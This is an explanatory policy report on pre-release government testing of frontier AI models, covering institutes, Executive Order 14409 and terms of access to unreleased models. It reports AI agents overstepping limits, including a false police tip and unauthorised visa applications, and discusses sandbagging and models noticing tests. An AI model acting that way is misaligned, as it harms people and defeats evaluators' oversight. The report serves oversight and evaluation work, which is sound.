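# How governments and their allies can test frontier AI models before release

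## What pre-release evaluation is and why allies would do it together

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Pre-release evaluation means testing such a model before its developer offers it to the public or to many customers. Developers run these tests themselves. The British government has also run them since November 2023, through what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and other governments have followed.

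The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives several reasons for governments to test AI systems. An outside tester has no stake in the answer and may find weaknesses that the developer missed. A state tester can also draw on national-security expertise that private testers lack. A test gives a snapshot of one system's abilities and weaknesses, but the institute considers the science too young for a test to certify that a system is safe.

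A year later, in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) proposed that allied governments share this work by assessing the gravest dangers of advanced AI together and preparing countermeasures. They called this coalition defence. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their co-authors included Eric Schmidt, who ran Google for a decade, and Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation. They had shown drafts to officials in several governments and to leading companies.

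### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of building a model. The developer first collects and cleans a very large amount of data, much of it from the internet. Next comes pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes an error, the training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between its units. These strengths, called weights, are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

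In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples, reward good outputs, and run tests, repeating these steps until the model meets their specification. Finally, they combine it with other components, such as a chat interface, web access, and filters that block harmful requests or answers, and deploy the finished system.

Because the filters are separate from the model, testers may learn little about the underlying model by testing the finished product. Recent gains have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, so a model can become more capable after a test without any new pre-training. The AI Security Institute would ideally test a model when it first passes the previous best during training, after a major update or the addition of a new tool, and when outsiders discover a better way to draw out its abilities.

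Developers can also use a model inside the company before releasing it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about this. A test timed to the public launch may therefore come too late for dangers that arise during internal use. The time for testing is also short. A US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

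### Why published weights raise the stakes

Most commercial models run on machines that the developer controls. Customers reach them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can watch for misuse, tighten a filter, or withdraw the model after release. It can therefore partly remedy a danger that testers missed.

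An open-weight model has no such remedy, because anyone can download the published weights and nobody can recall the copies. Zelikow and colleagues therefore wanted a presumption against publishing frontier weights without an independent evaluation first. Users can strip out a published model's refusals and train it further, for instance on virology papers to make it better at teaching someone to build a biological weapon. No company sees what they ask it. On this argument, testers should do what an adversary would do, which includes removing the guardrails and retraining the model on harmful data.

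The last reason is the most troubling for anyone who relies on testing, because later improvements in technique can raise a published model's abilities well beyond what an evaluation showed at release. A good test before publication reduces the risk of a mistake but cannot rule one out.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration was more cautious about restriction. It had concluded in July 2024 that the future was too uncertain to favour either openness or restriction, and advised continuous monitoring. A presumption adopted by allied governments would also not bind developers elsewhere, such as the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights in June 2026. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to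 seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If that pattern holds, testing a closed model in spring also gives a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download by autumn. This may be as good a reason to test closed models as the risks they pose themselves.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Capability is what a model can do, whether or not its developer wants it done. One common test of hacking ability is a "capture the flag" exercise. Testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system and give the model software tools to find it. If the model retrieves the flag, it has found a way in, and a program can score the result. The AI Security Institute uses such exercises extensively. It also tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons and whether they can carry out long sequences of actions without supervision.

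Safeguards are the measures meant to stop people from using a capability for harm. A tester might ask for help with a crime, receive a refusal, and then put the same request inside a story or split it into innocent-looking pieces. Testers measure how much skill and effort it takes to get the forbidden answer. Safeguards also interfere with capability tests, because a refusal can look just like inability, so testers want both the version customers will use and one with its refusals weakened or removed.

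Behaviour is what a model does unprompted. It matters most for AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Someone who checked only the final result would see the right flight and pass the agent. They would have to read every step to find a serious mistake along the way, such as paying with a card it had no permission to use. The same article mentions a real agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

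A release decision needs all of this together. Strong hacking ability may be tolerable in a model that has strong safeguards and runs on the developer's own machines. If the weights are published, the safeguards count for much less, and the decision has to rest mostly on the capability result.

### The threats a government has to assess

Zelikow and colleagues named two threats that governments must be able to judge with authority. The first is what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models possible, including biological and cyber attacks and surprises from hostile states whose models look nothing like those sold in the West. The second is loss of control of a highly capable misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

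The paper gives the second threat, loss of control, much less room than the first, misuse. That balance now looks dated. In October 2026 The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* attributed the closer scrutiny of AI safety to disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of rogue or undesired behaviour by their agents. Capability and safeguard tests mainly address misuse, so a government that followed the paper's emphasis too closely could underinvest in the behavioural tests that loss of control calls for.

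Much of the paper depends on a distinction between product safety and defence. In a product-safety evaluation, evaluators assess what could go wrong with a model that a company means to offer, including through misuse, and whether the risks are manageable in light of the benefits. Zelikow and colleagues leave the final balance to democratic government, informed by the evaluators. A threat assessment covers what an enemy could build or adapt, perhaps with military or criminal data that no company holds, whether or not anyone would ever sell the result.

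Product evaluation and threat assessment overlap in practice, because the same test of a dangerous capability can serve both and the same company engineers may have to help with both. But they differ in scope. In biology, for example, a product evaluator checks whether a chatbot's protections keep a novice away from dangerous instructions, while a threat assessor would also want to know how far a state laboratory could get with a model trained for the purpose.

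The paper therefore concluded that allied governments would probably have to work with models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". It compared this to vaccine research, in which scientists handle the pathogens they hope to defeat. A dangerous model can leak or be copied, just as a pathogen can escape, so the paper argued that governments must regulate the security of the work as they do for extreme biohazards. The vaccine comparison does not settle how much danger a government should create in order to study it, which remains a matter of judgement.

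Zelikow and colleagues gave two reasons not to leave all this to the developers. Companies have little incentive to work on an enemy's possible models, because the work is unlikely to make money and has nothing to do with their business plans. They also lack the threat intelligence and other classified information that the task may require.

The argument about incentives is limited, because developers do test their products for dangerous capabilities, and the paper itself says that a handful of them have most of the money, staff and expertise for product-safety evaluation. The argument about secret knowledge is stronger. To turn a test score into a judgement about risk, somebody has to know which steps toward an attack are hard for real attackers and which of those the model makes easier. The AI Security Institute reports from its own work that detailed modelling of this kind often requires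 highly sensitive information about paths to harm and the people who might take them. The institute has an obvious interest in saying so, but a company without access to intelligence can hardly get that information by hiring.

### Why this might be a task for allies

Zelikow and colleagues argued for a coalition because the researchers and resources behind AI come from many countries. Enough of the top researchers must believe that their work makes many countries safer rather than serving only one. AI firms depend on international networks of finance, data and equipment. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply of hardware outside China. Partners could pool expertise, research results, energy and capital.

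These reasons are not equally good. Control over a stage of chipmaking gives a country bargaining power, but not the expertise to evaluate a model. The paper partly acknowledges this by putting suppliers in a wider circle of cooperation, outside the small group that would do the sensitive testing. The points about talent and pooled expertise bear directly on evaluation. In 2024 the paper suggested that Britain might be ahead of the United States in sensitive security evaluations. If so, the United States also had something to gain from working with Britain, even though it had the developers.

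They also expected obstacles to multinational work from American security rules such as the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which control exports of defence technology. The larger difficulty turned out to be political. Britain has no major developer of its own, and in September 2026 news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In October, The Indian Express reported that a British minister had said testing of the latest models was under way. The 2024 argument explains why allies would benefit from working together, but it offers no way for a partner to hold the host country to the arrangement.

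### The public evaluators

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over models and relies on their goodwill.

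The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the standards agency NIST, at about the same time as the British one. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. The change does not alter any statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). By 12 October the body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although its published model assessments still carry the name CAISI.

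NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. The center is also tasked with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring US dominance of international standards. These last two tasks are hard to reconcile with the idea of an enterprise whose staff believe they are making many countries safer.

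At a summit in Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The British and American institutes went further and tested unreleased models together, under a memorandum of understanding that Zelikow and colleagues used as the starting point for their coalition.

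Artificial general intelligence means systems that match or exceed the upper limits of human ability across most or all kinds of mental work. The proposal takes no position on how soon such systems might arrive or how dangerous they would be. This strengthens the proposal, because a government can accept the case for testing without accepting anyone's forecast.

Zelikow and colleagues also saw no prospect that public institutions would match the companies' capital, staff and institutional knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while UK AISI has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and the Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year. Zelikow and colleagues therefore expected private companies to do most of the work, in partnership with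 governments. The public institutes would not have to repeat every costly test, but they would have to be able to judge the companies' work rigorously and reach their own conclusions.

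## Deciding what the state must test itself and which body does it

A government can form its own view of a frontier model in several ways, from reading the developer's test report closely to building dangerous models of its own. Methods that rely less on the developer's account require more staff, access and computing, but they can reveal things that less demanding methods miss. No government has the resources to use every method on every model, so each has to choose which questions to answer for itself and which body will answer them.

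### Four degrees of independence

The cheapest option is to read the developer's report critically. Reviewers need the full report rather than the published summary, a chance to question the engineers who ran the tests, and experience of running such tests themselves. They may notice that the developer gave the model only a few attempts at each task, or that the conclusion is stronger than the data support, but they cannot detect a result that the developer left out. They also cannot always tell whether a low score means that the model lacked the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out.

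Reviewers are also limited to what the developer thought to look for. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing between May and August 2026. Few reviewers would have thought to ask whether agents were submitting visa applications during testing.

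Repeating the developer's tests requires the same version of the model, the same questions and scoring program, and enough computing power for many runs, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The repeat shows whether the developer reported the score correctly and whether luck played a part, but not whether the test measured the right thing. The government will get the same uninformative score as the company if a biology test asks only for facts found in any textbook, and the same inflated score if the model saw the questions during training.

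A government that runs its own tests can ask questions the developer did not, using material the developer has never seen. To do this, it needs specialists in each risk area and usually a copy of the model altered to refuse fewer requests.

Such tests still have limits, which apply to the state's own tests as much as to a company's. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that testing whole systems or groups of agents instead of a single model adds many more sources of variation to the result.

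The last option is to build or adapt models that imitate what an adversary could make. To do this, the government needs model weights, computing power for further training, data that companies do not hold, and a secure place to work. Zelikow and colleagues argued that people who have built such a model can also tell intelligence agencies which signs to watch for in other countries, because they know what the work looks like from outside. In 2024 they thought that governments lacked the technical teams and infrastructure to build these models, although the United States had begun to develop some capacity at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

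Even this work can miss threats, because testers can imitate only the adversaries they can imagine. It also provides little evidence about whether a commercial product is safe to release, because the experimental model lacks the product's safeguards. A government could start by retraining an open-weight model, which requires no company's permission and far less computing power than training a new one.

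### How much company testing a government can rely on

Zelikow and colleagues thought institutes could judge company tests without repeating them all. They compared the problem to testing medicines and large aircraft before sale, where manufacturers do much of the testing and a public authority examines the results.

The claim is right about cost but less convincing about what judging involves. An aviation authority can check a manufacturer's tests against methods that engineers settled over decades, but Reuel told NPR that people have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Without an agreed method, a reviewer must rely mainly on experience of running such tests to judge a company's work, and an institute that stopped running them would soon lose that experience.

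A government that only reads the developer's reports can also miss what they leave out. A sensible institute would repeat a sample of the developer's tests, chosen without warning, much as a tax authority audits a sample of returns. Even a small sample can give the developer a reason to report carefully.

The state has to run some tests itself from the start, most clearly those that depend on secret information companies lack. It also has to test for severe dangers in biology and chemistry, because a mistake could kill many people and the developer has a financial interest in a reassuring result. Behavioural tests of agents are harder to assign. The state has no special knowledge there and the company holds most of the records, so the best use of a small state team may be to repeat a sample of the company's tests and add a few surprise scenarios. The developer can keep running routine tests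 for ordinary product faults.

On this view, the 2024 claim still works as a rule for most testing, but not for the gravest risks. It also sets a higher minimum for an institute than it seems to, because one that can only read reports cannot do what Zelikow and colleagues asked.

### Four candidates for the lead

The bodies that now do this work, or could, differ in where they sit and in what they can demand.

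| Body | Home | Power over developers | Other interests close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None | The department also promotes the technology industry |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department, within NIST | None; voluntary agreements | Defending American AI firms against foreign rules; closer ties to the White House |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of Defense | None; voluntary framework under an executive order | Collecting foreign intelligence |
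| EU AI Office | European Commission | Can demand information and access; the Commission can fine | Enforcing the EU's own AI law |

UK AISI has no legal power over developers, so they have less to fear from being candid with it. Zelikow and colleagues wanted a similar separation in their coalition, where the people who assess threats would not regulate the industry and would keep at arm's length from those who do, while still passing them relevant information. They also noted that Britain had created a process for its institute to work with the security services, so a civilian body can still have access to secret information. The weakness of having no legal power is that a developer can stop cooperating at any time, including at the request of its own government.

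CAISI has the same weakness, and its domestic position is less secure because it still exists at the discretion of the executive branch. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June 2026, but there is no sign that Congress had enacted it by early December.

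Events since the spring show why a statute would matter. The center gained a director in April and lost him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. In August members of Congress began to ask why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently become more directly involved, and that center officials had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the findings. Others think that closeness to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Both may be right, and a law that fixed the center's tasks and required it to publish would reduce the risk of political interference without giving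 up the benefits of access to the president.

Supporters of a voluntary system see less need for legislation. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that developers could agree to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. It warned that later administrations would use any regulatory choke point as a tool of political power. The warning is reasonable, but it also applies to informal pressure, and a statute can at least set limits that a court will enforce.

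The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with real power to compel providers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, largely through the Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a risk at European level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a provider refuses access, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

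These powers suit supervision better than pre-release testing. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it does not require the Office's approval for release. The Office therefore has stronger authority once a model is on sale in Europe. It is also the regulator, an arrangement Zelikow and colleagues wanted to avoid. Companies have good reason to answer a regulator's questions accurately but less reason to volunteer information.

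### Executive Order 14409

In October 2024 a presidential memorandum made the American civilian institute a hub that could also do classified work with the security agencies, as Zelikow and colleagues described. In June 2026 the United States moved the lead on cyber risk to an intelligence agency.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (secret tests and scoring rules) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to find the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order does not define that term and leaves the determination to the Director of the NSA, who consults the National Cyber Director, the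 president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the defence department. NIST has a consulting role in the wider process, but its director is not among the officials named for this decision.

The threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model. A critic of the framework argued in Tech Policy Press that any such trigger should serve only as a screen. Under the critic's proposal, officials would also test for other dangerous capabilities, check for changes after training, and consider whether the developer means to publish the weights.

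The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, which receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The 30 days therefore end at this early release, which may come some time before the public launch. Because 30 days is a maximum, a window of a week would also fit the wording.

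Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The president had little choice. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that a compulsory scheme would need a new law from Congress or authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke.

Several observers doubt that participation is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expected informal pressure on companies that stay out, because voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become the expected standard. The administration has also applied more direct pressure, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according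 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers that saw this happen to a competitor may not feel free to decline a review.

Such pressure can get models to the testers, but it is a poor substitute for a legal right. It depends on who holds office and their relationship with the company, and it gives testers no legal basis for insisting on more time. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It added that the order relied on existing appropriations and did not make clear who would supply the technical resources for the benchmarks.

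### The framework nobody outside has seen

The agencies met their deadline. A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete and that talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). If the NSA got access to every model, the threshold would lose much of its purpose.

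CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the document was still unpublished and had no release date. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Most of what is known about participation comes from the companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive".

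The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters more to an allied institute than anything in the published order, which does not mention foreign testers.

### One agency as author and examiner

Mingyan Liu raised a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She reads the order as having the Director of the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. She objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, which weakens the credibility of the whole framework. The order clearly lets the director decide the threshold, but it has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model meets it, which leaves a little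 doubt about who makes that second decision. Liu is probably right about how the system works in practice, because the tests are classified and the NSA has the central role in them.

Liu's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Examples are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Department of Defense would designate some of these centers as third-party assessors of the models, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. She borrowed this arrangement from FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services. The centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience of AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

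The proposal deals well with commercial conflicts of interest, but less well with Liu's own complaint. The Department of Defense would choose the assessors, already has contracts with them, and is the NSA's parent department. Such an assessor could catch a faulty test or a scoring error, but would find it harder to tell its sponsor that the threshold was in the wrong place. A center that answered to another department, or a second opinion from CAISI, would be more independent of the agency that wrote the standard.

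Governments have good reasons to keep part of the testing system secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would lose their meaning. Publishing tasks drawn from intelligence about real attackers could also expose the source of that intelligence. Publishing a precise threshold would reveal to hostile states what the United States considers dangerous and perhaps what it can measure.

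If handovers take up most of a 30-day window, little time is left for testing. Liu accepted that another assessor would add time and cost, but thought this manageable because the centers already work under defence contracts. That is plausible for the paperwork but less certain for the testing, since a new team would have to learn the benchmarks before it could assess anything quickly.

None of these reasons requires the government to hide the whole framework. It could publish who may take part, which kinds of danger the tests cover, how a developer can dispute a result and how many models it has reviewed, without revealing any of the test tasks. Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the criteria, and that the usual public consultation on federal standards will not take place. Publishing the procedure would solve part of that problem with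 little risk to security.

### Civilian or intelligence lead

The main argument for having an intelligence agency such as the NSA lead the testing is that it knows how capable states attack networks. Its staff also already hold the clearances they need. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

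An agency that gathers intelligence from foreign computer systems could itself use a model that finds unknown software flaws, so it may prefer to keep quiet about an ability that a civilian tester would want fixed. Foreign developers may hesitate for another reason. Ropes & Gray warned that submitting a model to an American signals intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in the developer's home country.

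Zelikow and colleagues considered this choice in 2024 and were reluctant to second-guess officials in Washington and London, who preferred to keep the civilian institutes in the lead and connect them to the intelligence agencies. The events of 2026 do not give a strong reason to abandon that preference. Cyber tests need the NSA's knowledge, but they do not need the NSA to choose the threshold, run the tests and keep the results. A civilian body could set the questions, ask the agency to contribute what it knows about real attacks, and publish what it safely can.

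The two sides can work together. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA issued joint guidance on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without being instructed to (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026). This is only modest evidence that shared testing would run smoothly, because general guidance is easier to agree on than a verdict on one company's unreleased model.

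Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November with Republican Mike Lawler of New York, would divide the roles differently. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the defence department, the NSA and others. The NSA would then review covered models for chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. Developers would have to provide access and information about training and safety tests before first release and after substantial modifications. The review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

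This would partly separate the author of the standard from the examiner and close the gap the executive order leaves in biology. It would also give the NSA more work in fields where it has less obvious expertise. The bill had only reached committee in November and will lapse with the old Congress in January 2027 unless it passes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that another bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, was still being rewritten that month.

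### The position in December 2026

On 4 October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a coordinating group that does not itself test models, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to assess risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play. Clayton told an interviewer that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reported that the group was considering compulsory incident reporting. Its charter refers to strengthening the federal response under existing authorities, so it may not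 recommend new testing powers. Civilian agencies also start at a disadvantage because an intelligence chief leads the review.

The other addition is private: in the White House accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Companies face no penalty for breaking their promises and need not publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*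 (2026).

An auditor with good access could repeat a developer's tests or run new ones, which would be better than relying on the developer's word. Such audits could also take over much of the routine checking that a public institute cannot afford. But the company chooses the auditor, and NPR found that outside evaluators had little bargaining power and possible conflicts of interest. If it relied on these audits, the institute would have to judge the auditor's work as well as the developer's. It would need the auditor's full report to do so, and the accord does not promise that report to any government.

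## Getting access to an unreleased model

A government can test only what a developer lets it use. The EU can demand access to models on sale in Europe, but British and American institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. The terms of those agreements largely determine what the institutes can learn from their tests.

Suppose an institute gives an unreleased model 100 problems typical of a virology laboratory, and the model solves ten. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but refuse to use it, either openly or by answering vaguely. It may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. Or the testers may have failed at elicitation, the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out a model's full ability. The low score is reassuring only if the model lacks the ability, and testers who can only send questions and read answers often cannot tell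 whether it does.

### Which model, for how long and how many attempts

The agreement has to name the models it covers. Besides the version the developer plans to launch, testers want checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If a checkpoint from before the model was trained to refuse harmful requests solves 50 of the problems in a virology test and the finished model solves ten, the later training has probably hidden the ability without removing it. The agreement should also cover models that the company so far uses only internally.

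Time is usually the tightest limit on outside testers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed public evaluation reports and found that these testers tend to get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers can run the tests they already have, but they rarely have time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. The institute in the example would get its score of ten but run out of time before it could find the reason for it.

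The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act's rules, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. That would just fit inside the 30-day window in the American executive order, if a developer granted the full 30 days. An agreement should count the testing period from when testers have a working connection to the right version of the model, because a week of technical trouble can otherwise use up a quarter of a 20-business-day period.

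Query limits matter because a model's answers vary between attempts. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average, a tester who makes 20 attempts will see no success about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67). With 200 attempts, the chance of seeing no success falls below 2 per cent. Someone trying to misuse the model can keep asking, so a tester needs to be able to do the same. The limits developers set for ordinary customers may be too low for this.

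### Telling inability from refusal and sandbagging

A reduced-safeguard version is probably the most valuable thing a developer can provide. The developer makes one by leaving out the training that teaches a model to refuse, which produces a "helpful-only" model, and by switching off the separate filters. The institute then gives the same 100 problems to this version and the one with safeguards. If the score rises from 10 to 60 without safeguards, refusals explain most of the gap. If it stays at 10, refusals are probably not the reason for the low score, but sandbagging and poor elicitation remain possible. The agreement should require the developer to state what it removed, because testers who believe all refusals are gone can misread the results if some remain.

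Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see only a summary, so testers have to ask for the original text. It may show the model working towards a correct answer and then holding it back, or noting that the question looks like a test. Such a passage is strong evidence of either behaviour, but its absence is much weaker evidence against it, because the written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer.

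Fine-tuning means training the model further on the testers' own examples. The institute could train it on worked solutions to 20 similar problems and then retest it on the original 100. A large improvement after so little training would suggest that the model already had most of the knowledge. The institute would need to interpret the result carefully, because training can also teach the model new skills. The distinction hardly matters for an open-weight model, or one that customers will be able to fine-tune, because users could make the same improvement themselves.

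Testers can learn more from each attempt if they see the probabilities behind it. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester who can see these probabilities may find, without making hundreds of attempts, that the model has a 2 per cent chance of giving the right answer. The method works best for short answers, such as those to multiple-choice questions.

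The deepest access is to the model's internal workings. It lets testers read activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a question, and train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in them that go with lying or holding back. According to Charnock and colleagues, this kind of access has been the most useful for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open-weight models, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had used it on a closed model. A government that asks for it now should expect to spend part of its time finding out whether the methods work.

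### Documents and staff

Evaluators can answer some questions faster by reading the developer's documents than by running tests. The system prompt, which contains instructions the developer places before each conversation, may include one to avoid virology. A low virology score is more believable if the subject is on the developer's list of topics removed from the training data. If the developer's own testers got 60 correct answers where the institute got 10, the institute failed to elicit what the model could do.

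Companies vary widely in how much of this they show. OpenAI assured METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance can catch a gross error, but it gives a tester nothing to examine. Anthropic went further when METR reviewed one of its risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of the report. METR also tried to indicate where its conclusions rested on evidence that readers could not see, which is a good practice for governments to copy.

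Engineers know things that are never written down, such as which prompts worked and which tests the company dropped. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That same month OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak. An agreement should therefore state what staff may discuss with testers and protect those who keep to it.

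### Records, publication and later changes

Both sides hold sensitive records when a test ends. The institute has transcripts that may contain dangerous instructions. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer may have a log of the institute's questions, and training a later model on those questions would spoil the test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a testbed programme that NIST started in July to evaluate models on sequestered data. But questions sent to a company's server are hard to sequester without a contract that limits how the company may use them.

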